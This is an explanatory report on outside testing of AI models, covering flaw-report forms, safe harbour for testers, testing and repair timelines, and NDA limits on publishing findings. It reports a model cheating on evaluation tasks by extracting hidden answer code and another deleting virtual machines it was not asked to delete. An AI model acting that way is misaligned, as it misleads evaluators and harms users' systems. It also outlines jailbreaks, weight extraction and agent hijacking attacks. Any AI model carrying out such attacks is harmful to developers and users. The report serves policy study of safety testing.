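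One weakness is that the developer writes the document against which the panel judges it, so a vague statement of intent would leave little to report. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" rule, which makes flaws in a use the developer did not plan reportable if enough people use the model that way. They arranged a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, where participants submitted reports through a dedicated platform and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues see the trial as evidence that structured outside evaluation is feasible at scale. However, companies that agree to join a conference exercise have less at stake than a developer defending a commercial release.

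Existing forms differ widely in the information they collect. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. OpenAI's security form on the platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Testers wanted short forms, but the staff who received the reports wanted detail. Most systems collected only the model's name or left further details to free text, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the tester used the website, the programming interface or another company's product.

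The researchers' own form, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and skips questions that earlier answers make irrelevant. Their sample report describes an attack on OpenAI's programming interface, which let users adjust and read the probabilities of possible next words. The tester combined many of these readings to reconstruct part of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

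| Field | Entry in the sample report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | OpenAI, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Identifies the developer and product |
| Description | The tester extracted the final layer of two models, ada and babbage, with a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ | Explains what happened and how accurate the copy was |
| Classification | Harm has already occurred: yes. Malicious use is possible: yes. Child sexual abuse material: no | Determines the later questions and suggested recipients |
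| Severity and prevalence | High; uncommon | Helps staff set priorities |
| Policy violation | Weights should stay private; the attack may breach terms on reverse engineering | Explains why the behaviour is a flaw |
| Harm and those affected | Loss of proprietary information; developers and organisations | Indicates who needs to know |
| Attacker's access | Ordinary queries, with no view of the model's internals | Shows how easily others could try it |
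| Steps to reproduce | The settings to use and the mathematical method, with code available | Lets engineers repeat the attack |
| Plans to publish | Yes, within 1 to 30 days, through OpenAI and a general flaw database | Tells the developer how long it has |

A completed form can still contain misleading entries. The system field in this example lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the tester extracted the full layer from ada and babbage. The report is also classified as a harm that has already occurred, although the tester discovered the flaw through testing. Staff who sorted reports by these fields alone could investigate the wrong model or mistake a research result for an attack in progress. For a jailbreak, the developer would also want to know how many attempts succeeded, and FLARE-AI has an optional field for statistical evidence.

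Security researchers tried early versions of the form by filing flaws they had already found, and these trials led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster triage.

### Flaws that several developers share

A universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but reporting it to one does not necessarily warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Testers therefore have to find each company's reporting channel and fill in a different form each time, and some will probably stop after the first.

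Anthropic's older disclosure policy asked researchers to send a separate report to every affected organisation (Anthropic, 2026). That programme closed to new reports in May 2026. Under the current bounty, Anthropic says it will never stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities elsewhere, but it asks them not to tell third parties about a flaw in its own systems without written confirmation. A tester could presumably tell Google about an attack on Google's product, but would need that confirmation before saying that the same attack works on Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had argued that model developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to each other.

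*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and others, proposes coordination for AI similar to CERT/CC's work in software security. It calls for standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for testers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure for distributing reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could tag reports so that organisations can subscribe to the relevant ones. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those about cybersecurity.

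FLARE-AI can send one report to several recipients that the tester selects, which saves the tester work. A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, but FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report by default. Testers can also download the report and send it themselves.

Responsibility is also unclear when one company builds a product on another's model. In a January 2024 letter to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote that he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft used in its own products. When he reported it to Microsoft in December 2023, the company told him to report it to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model, and removed the post after Microsoft's legal department told him to.

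Both companies said they had investigated and that Jones's technique did not bypass their safeguards. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right, and Jones had no independent panel to appeal to. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in Microsoft's position either forward such reports to the model's developer or tell testers which models they use and where to report problems.

### Legal protection for testers

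Testers without a contract may also take a legal risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading developers' terms of service banned much of the work that exposes flaws, including jailbreaking. It also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The paper draws on the researchers' own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so it does not establish how often suspensions happen.

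They asked developers for two kinds of safe harbour, meaning protection for people who test in good faith. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting around technical locks on copyrighted material. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research.

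The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their use of the model. Alternatively, the company could offer a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts, preferably with independent review.

The main objection is that malicious users could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on how people behaved, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. Protecting accounts is harder because the company has to judge people while they are still using the model, so Longpre and colleagues suggest having a trusted organisation approve researchers. They also argue that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

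Developers have given researchers some legal protection. After reading the researchers' early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the researchers thought the limits were still unclear. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Because the bounty excludes model behaviour, someone who looks for jailbreaks cannot be sure that the promise applies. Across the industry, Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. These figures are a poor measure of how much research the clauses protect.

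A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a policy is easier to change than a statute. The policy's definition of this research covers work on security flaws and may not include tests for bias or dangerous advice.

Some tests can produce illegal material. If an image model generates child sexual abuse material, keeping the image as evidence or attaching it to a report may be a crime. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI study gave testers guidance on this. FLARE-AI starts with a question about such material and, if any is involved, blocks the normal submission and directs the tester to the appropriate authorities. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should issue clear rules for testing models that can generate illegal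 content, and that reliable protection from prosecution may require legislation.

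## How long testers get and how quickly developers respond

Even with permission to test and a working channel for reports, a tester needs time to find a problem, the developer needs time to fix it, and someone needs time to check the fix. Developers often publish how long a test lasted, but less often how long the fix or retest took.

### Time to test

The Substack author miclchen gathered testing periods from system cards and testers' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so table rows based only on this compilation are less certain than the others. The table also includes figures from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The weekday counts are approximate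 and ignore public holidays.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time to test | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 10 to 15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues |
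| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | "Two weeks" (4 to 14 November) | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | 36 days | 26 | OpenAI |
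| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | 0 | Ticong |

These are only the disclosed periods. Many other models had outside tests of unknown length, and a tester with seven days of access may not have spent all seven testing. Accounts of the same test can also differ. OpenAI said METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days, while METR said it lasted three weeks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days as the length of a test for most risks and test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for "substantially novel systems". Charnock and colleagues say the code requires the 20 days of companies that sign it, but miclchen quotes softer wording, in which the period is "appropriate".

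Only the red teamers who worked on GPT-5.6 had more than 20 weekdays. They got access on 3 June, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. But at the US government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The red teamers had had 17 weekdays by then.

METR came close to the benchmark with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint 20 weekdays before the release, although its work took about three weeks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI had given evaluators much more access than usual and that this helped METR do a more meaningful evaluation than before.

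A tester with one to three weeks can run existing tests, try familiar attacks and find the more obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues argue that this is usually too little time to design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. The tester may then miss a dangerous capability because they never found the right way to draw it out. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

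Developers can partly make up for short testing periods by giving testers more access and information. For example, testers who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word get results that vary less between runs, so they need fewer runs. Extra documents help less, because testers with only a few days may not have time to read them.

Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time, may delay the release, and leave more time for the model to change before the public receives it.

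### When the model changes during the test

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, shows how quickly a two-week test can shrink. METR published this timeline for November 2025:

- On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint. The next day it received a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model's training and use.
- On 7 November it received another checkpoint.
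- On 10 November OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- On 11 November METR learned that the checkpoint from 7 November was the final one.
- On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected its main results after the notice about the bug, so a draft based on them had to be ready within about two days. It had wanted to compare the model's performance in different agent software, but could not run all the versions on the same tasks. METR blamed its infrastructure for this, so more time might not have made the comparison complete. It also read the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts and said it hoped to cover all its main tests in future.

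The short test was easier to defend for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than it would have been for a bigger advance, because METR judged the model to be a small, low-risk step beyond GPT-5, which it had tested for longer. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify, such as a statement that no known evidence contradicted METR's results.

### The days between the result and the release

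Even a long test may leave the developer little time to act. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released the model three days later. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5. If they began on 13 November 2025, they ended on Thursday 20 November, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its release.

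Some testing continues after a model's release. Red teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched the model on 13 May. OpenAI could therefore act on anything they found in the last six weeks only after people were already using the model.

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later, on Thursday 7 August, with only three full working days in between.

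If METR had reported a serious problem on that Friday, OpenAI could have corrected a faulty product setting, tightened a filter, withheld a feature or changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI uses such instructions to tell its models when to ask users to confirm a risky action, partly because it can update them quickly.

Retraining the model would have been much harder to fit in. Even if OpenAI had finished retraining over the weekend, METR would have had only three working days to repeat three weeks of work on the new model. OpenAI would have had to postpone the release, ship the retrained model with little outside testing, or ship the old one with a temporary safeguard.

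METR's conclusions were reassuring, so OpenAI did not face this choice. Other testers had also started earlier. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints, though it is not fully independent because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. UK AISI had been attacking the safeguards since May.

### Time to repair

The fastest repair with a published time was to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and use a computer on someone's behalf. CAISI, the US government's testing body, had early access to it and kept testing after the release. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws that an attacker could use to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

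CAISI first thought the product's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model itself, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

OpenAI took slightly longer to fix a flaw reported by Zenity Labs, a private security firm. Zenity found that an employee who clicked on a specially made link could unknowingly create a ChatGPT agent that took orders from an attacker's emails. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw That Could Let Attackers Forge an AI*, Zenity reported the flaw on Thursday 4 June 2026, and OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had a fix on Monday 8 June. SecurityWeek calls this a three-day repair, presumably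 counting from the day OpenAI accepted the report.

Both cases involved ordinary software as well as a model, which gave OpenAI's engineers something specific to correct.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 took longer and involved many smaller repairs. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards against biological misuse. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

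OpenAI sped up UK AISI's testing by giving it help that a real attacker would not have. UK AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations and see why an attack had failed. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and built special configurations so the testers could examine one safeguard at a time.

UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI describes three kinds of response:

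- Engineers changed the product. For example, some settings had allowed harmful material to pass in or out without triggering the filters.
- Staff corrected the way the system enforced OpenAI's policies.
- OpenAI gave some of its classifiers, the models that sort harmful content from harmless content, more training on their weak points.

UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and an attacker developing one would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. OpenAI did not publish a date for each report and fix, so outsiders cannot work out how long a typical fix took.

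### Why a learned tendency takes longer to fix

A filter is separate from the model it protects, so engineers can update it without changing the model or repeating the tests of the model's other behaviour. If a tester finds a phrase that gets past the filter, engineers can add the phrase to its training examples, check that the retrained filter still lets harmless requests through, and switch it on.

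A model learns tendencies such as cheating, so the developer can't fix them by correcting a single line of code. The developer has to collect or create examples, train the model to behave differently, and then check whether the behaviour has improved in situations unlike the training examples and whether the training has made something else worse.

OpenAI's biology results show how a model's responses to harmless and harmful requests can change together. When training GPT-5.6, OpenAI added examples to correct earlier models' mistakes of refusing too little and refusing too much. The main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then accepted 98.9% of the harmless biology requests in OpenAI's tests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But its rate of safe responses to the most severe requests fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the added examples may not explain the whole change.

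Developers sometimes use a quick fix until they can train a better one. OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to stop them from overwriting a user's files. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to be careful without those instructions. On the test of avoiding overwrites alone, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

The outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol revealed both kinds of problem, and OpenAI handled them on different timescales. The four private red-teaming organisations looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, which is a harder problem to fix. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

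The cheating also spoiled the measurement. METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a person. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number reliable.

In OpenAI's own simulations, Sol was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for when working as a coding agent. In one case it could not find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it ran the clean-up on three others. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came partly from Sol's greater persistence. That persistence makes Sol more useful on long tasks, so training away the behaviour could also remove some of that benefit.

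OpenAI released Sol 13 days after METR published its report. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model's coding work and said that reducing the behaviour was a major focus of research for future models. Lack of time was probably not the only reason it left this work to future models, since it also considered the absolute rates of the behaviour low.

Better resistance to jailbreaks in the model itself also came with a later release. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. The developer can put a new filter around a model already in use, but customers may have to wait for the next model to get a change in the model itself.

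### Time to retest

The simplest retest repeats the attack that worked. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that got past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards on 10% of tasks in a set of hacking exercises. After OpenAI added further protections, the same attack succeeded on none of them, though a tester might still get through with a variation.

UK AISI tested Sol's cyber safeguards in several rounds, with OpenAI making improvements between them. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI still expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

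Sometimes the tester cannot confirm that a fix works. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, and OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration to confirm this. OpenAI said its other outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

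Retesting a tendency takes longer because measuring a low rate takes many runs. Suppose a model deceives its user once in every 1,000 tasks. A tester who runs 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no deception, even if the developer's fix had no effect. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 runs with no deception. That is practical for short questions, but much harder for tasks that take an agent hours.

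A lower rate of misbehaviour can also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. METR took some comfort in Sol's misbehaviour being obvious and OpenAI having detected it, but would worry about hidden misbehaviour if a future model appeared to behave much better. METR thinks a conventional test before release cannot settle whether a model is avoiding detection, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

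### Time to notify the developer

The tester can also take time to report a problem. In July 2026 two testing organisations, Irregular and UK AISI, discovered that OpenAI models had acted outside the intended limits of their cybersecurity tests. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. UK AISI detected its incident on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. OpenAI (2026) published an account of both incidents on 4 August.

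UK AISI may have needed those days to establish what had happened, since its tests also involved another developer's models. OpenAI said it would review its arrangements with outside testers and set up clearer procedures for notification and escalation.

### Comparison with the 90-day norm

OpenAI's repairs took one business day and four days, far less than Project Zero's 90-day deadline or the median of 42 days in its 2026 log. The comparison somewhat favours AI developers. Project Zero reports many flaws in phones and other products where a fix has to pass through several companies, whereas OpenAI could repair its own servers directly. Project Zero also logs the slow cases, while the AI figures come from one developer and a few reports that somebody chose to publicise, so a jailbreak that took OpenAI three months to fix might never become public.

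Project Zero also sets the deadline itself, whereas in early-access testing the main deadline is usually the release date, which the developer chooses. Testers who run late have to leave something out or publish a less certain result, but no public rule requires the developer to finish a repair by a particular day.

A 90-day limit could also end after the developer has released its next model. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) with the model on 23 April 2026, and GPT-5.6 became generally available 77 days later. If a tester had reported a flaw on GPT-5.5's release day, the limit would have ended 13 days after GPT-5.6 became available. By then, OpenAI might have fixed the flaw in only one of the models, so a deadline for AI findings would probably have to cover both.

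## Confidentiality agreements and the right to publish

A deadline puts pressure on a developer only if the tester is free to publish once the deadline passes, and people who test unreleased models often aren't allowed to. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal specified information. In November 2025 OpenAI published parts of these agreements, including some of the rules that determine whether a finding becomes public.

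### OpenAI's contract terms

The published clauses appear to come from at least two agreements. One calls the tester a "Supplier", who provides a service to OpenAI, and another refers to a "Researcher". OpenAI describes the clauses as illustrative, and other terms in the full contracts may change their effect.

Under the supplier agreement, the tester has to keep three kinds of information confidential:

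- what they learn about OpenAI's business, products and research while doing the job
- their own "work product"
- the terms of the agreement itself

The clauses do not define work product, but they refer to work that the tester "created or discovered", which presumably includes test results and findings. A tester who discovers a harm therefore has to treat the discovery as OpenAI's confidential information. Exceptions cover information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that somebody else lawfully gave them. If OpenAI describes a finding in a system card, the tester can repeat what the card contains, but not the details OpenAI left out.

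The supplier agreement lets testers use their work for research, teaching and academic publication, on three conditions. The use must not be commercial. It must not reveal confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand. OpenAI must also review and approve the text in writing before the tester publishes it or shows it to anyone else. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit the review to those grounds. The clause also sets no deadline for OpenAI to answer, so a tester who gets no reply may not publish.

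A model is "non-public" if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the tester proposes to publish. This definition applies separately to each version and snapshot, and both a non-public model and everything it produces are confidential. The restriction can end on launch day for the released version, but it continues for any checkpoint that OpenAI never releases. Under these terms, METR would have needed permission to publish results from its early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max even after the launch.

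The researcher agreement is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, broadly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. OpenAI could argue that some results from an unreleased model qualify. Researchers can also publish noncommercial work without approval if their results come from a generally available version.

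The researcher agreement also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the researcher tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This would cover a researcher who receives a court summons, but not obviously one who warns a regulator without being asked.

### A finding in a checkpoint that is never released

Suppose OpenAI gives a tester a checkpoint on 1 March 2027. That day the tester finds that it encourages a simulated user with an eating disorder to stop eating. OpenAI trains the model further, launches a later version on 1 April and never releases the March checkpoint. On a plain reading of the clauses, the tester's position would be as follows:

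| What the tester wants to publish | Supplier agreement | Researcher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The March finding, before launch | Needs written approval | Needs written approval |
| The March finding, after launch | Needs written approval | Needs written approval |
| The same harm in the released model | Needs written approval if the tester found it as part of the job | Free to publish in noncommercial research |
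| The March finding, from 1 March 2029 | Needs written approval | Free to publish, unless it is a trade secret |

Before the launch, the tester can report the harm to OpenAI but cannot ask an outside psychiatrist how serious it is without permission.

After the launch, the tester's best option is to repeat the test on the public model as an ordinary user. If the harm is still there, they can publish that result, but they cannot say that they told OpenAI about it in March. Readers would learn that the model has a problem, but not that OpenAI knew about it when it released the model, which they would need to know to judge the release decision.

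If the harm has disappeared from the public model, the tester has nothing to report about that model. The lost information then matters less to users, but other developers would miss a warning that similar training could produce the same behaviour.

By March 2029 the finding would probably be mainly of historical interest. OpenAI would release about nine more models in two years if it kept to the interval between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

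### Approval in practice

OpenAI does approve publications. It lists three that came out after its review: METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. Published results are sometimes unflattering. For example, METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating before the model's general release.

This evidence is incomplete because, if OpenAI refused a tester permission to publish, the tester would normally have to keep the refusal confidential. Outsiders can count the published reports, but they do not know how many testers asked for permission or what they removed to get it.

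Three developers answered questions about outside testing in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and two described their publication terms. OpenAI said that evaluators may publish without its approval if they test a released model independently, which any customer can do. Results from before release are under NDA or need prior approval. OpenAI publishes extracts from testers' reports in its system cards, using text that the two sides have agreed on or written together, but it has "the final say" over what goes in. It sometimes writes its own summary, which it shows to the tester before release.

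Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected four different arrangements, ranging from letting evaluators publish without approval to publishing their reports itself, possibly after redaction. It also said it had committed in advance to reproduce an independent report in full. These answers look more open than OpenAI's, but outsiders cannot check them because Zhipu declined to name its testers. The answers may also describe plans, since Zhipu wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with the testers.

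xAI said that it had not commissioned any independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release. It therefore skipped the question about publication.

The survey responses do not include Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and less is public about their contracts with testers, though what testers have published gives some indication of the terms. METR had final approval of its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 and has published five reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports since October 2025. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This control over confidential evidence is narrower than control over everything a tester discovers. But these arrangements all involve METR, a well-known evaluator, and a lone specialist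 may get worse terms.

### Time to fix a finding before publication

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessments, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin reports that developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions.

This is closer to coordinated vulnerability disclosure than the 2025 contract terms are. A period for repairs implies that publication will follow, and an assessor can turn down a request, whereas under the 2025 terms testers cannot publish without written approval. However, a statement of principles does not change signed contracts, so testers would benefit only if OpenAI wrote the same terms into its agreements.

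The repair period also needs an end date, which in software security the finder usually sets. A developer could reasonably ask for a few days to retrain a filter, but it might need until its next model to change a learned tendency such as cheating. If the period lasted until the repair was complete, the developer could delay publication by working slowly. A fixed limit would prevent this, perhaps with a short extension if the developer could show it was close to a fix. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's later terms for embedded assessors include a section on disclosure periods.

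### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

Testers can also set their own terms. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 as a minimum standard for independent evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's conditions. Evaluators need enough access, computing power and time, as well as control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. They should also be open about their methods.

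SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, explains how it applies these conditions to its own work. Its public reports disclose:

- which versions of the model it tested, with which settings and tools, and for how long
- whether that access was enough and, if not, how the shortage probably affected its judgement of the risk
- whether the developer paid for the work
- any other relevant conflicts of interest
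- whether redactions materially affect the conclusions

SecureBio sends the developer its report before publication so that the developer can identify confidential business information. The developer has no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio prefers to publish its own report alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Evaluators differ on what they accept. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, while METR accepts access and free model use but no pay for its evaluations.

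An organisation that refuses fees from developers can still have financial ties to them. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, received no revenue directly from developers in 2025. But according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue came from donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce designed the policy to meet AEF-1's requirement for a published conflict-of-interest policy, and it at least lets readers take these ties into account.

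Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard still leaves large loopholes. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while hoping to be hired by the company whose model they are testing. He also objects that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Adan and colleagues point out that organisations which already had good access to models and computing power did most of the drafting, so poorer evaluators may struggle to meet the standard however independent they are.

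AEF-1 is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's contract terms. An evaluator cannot fully explain the restrictions on its work if the contract makes them confidential, and it does not fully control its report if it needs the developer's approval to publish. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release and says it follows AEF-1 for every assessment. It may have negotiated better terms than those OpenAI published, or OpenAI may have approved its reports without demanding changes.

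Developers could remove this uncertainty by letting testers publish their terms. More than 100 people have called for this openness for evaluators who work inside companies by signing AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November, gives the main terms of its placement, including a ban on publishing results about internal-only models.

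### The artists who leaked Sora

Some early users have publicly rejected their terms of access. In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, posted a tool on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The tool let anyone make videos with Sora, which OpenAI had not yet released.

In an open letter posted with the tool, the artists complained that hundreds of people were testing Sora without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They saw the programme as more about publicity than creative work or criticism. OpenAI suspended early access to Sora within hours. It said taking part was voluntary and artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. It released Sora to paying customers about two weeks later.

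The leak shows that OpenAI applied approval rules to people who were not safety assessors. It is not evidence that OpenAI suppressed a harm, because the artists' letter was about pay and control and did not describe a safety problem. But if an artist had made a video that revealed a serious weakness in Sora's safeguards, the same rules would have stopped them from showing it to anyone.

The leak was also a poor way to publicize a finding. It gave strangers access to an unreleased product, and the suspension interrupted the work of testers who were not involved. A tester who objects only to a publication rule would do less damage by describing the rule, but even that can breach OpenAI's supplier agreement.

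### Comparison with software security

The table compares someone without a contract who finds a flaw in public software to someone who tests an unreleased model under OpenAI's supplier agreement.

| | Security researcher without a contract | Tester under OpenAI's supplier agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | Yes, by default; waiting is a courtesy | Only with written approval |
| Deadline | Usually 45 to 120 days, set by the finder or a coordinator | None in the published clauses |
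| Who decides on redaction | The finder, who may consult the vendor | OpenAI, because it can withhold approval |
| Risks of speaking without permission | Criticism from the vendor; sometimes legal threats | A claim for breach of contract; loss of access and future work |

Security researchers who accept a bug bounty that requires silence also give up control over publication, so their position is closer to that of testers. But they can usually find out the rules before they start looking for flaws. A tester has to accept an NDA before seeing an unreleased model, without knowing what they will want to say about it.

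A safe harbour would not necessarily help testers who have signed an NDA, because it mainly protects people who test without permission. These testers already have permission to test, but the NDA restricts what they can disclose. A developer can also respond to disclosure without going to court. Nathan Labenz says OpenAI did this when it dropped him from testing GPT-4.

Testers can avoid these restrictions by testing a model without the developer's help. METR labels three of its listed evaluations, all of Chinese models, as having "no company involvement". Testers who work this way are not bound by an NDA, but they can only start once the model is public, which is too late to influence the decision to release it.

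### The case for secrecy

OpenAI's main argument for NDAs is that they let it share information it would otherwise withhold. Developers mostly grant early access voluntarily, so one that worries about what testers will publish can invite fewer of them or show them less. A useful test therefore probably requires some confidentiality, and how much depends on what the developer needs to protect.

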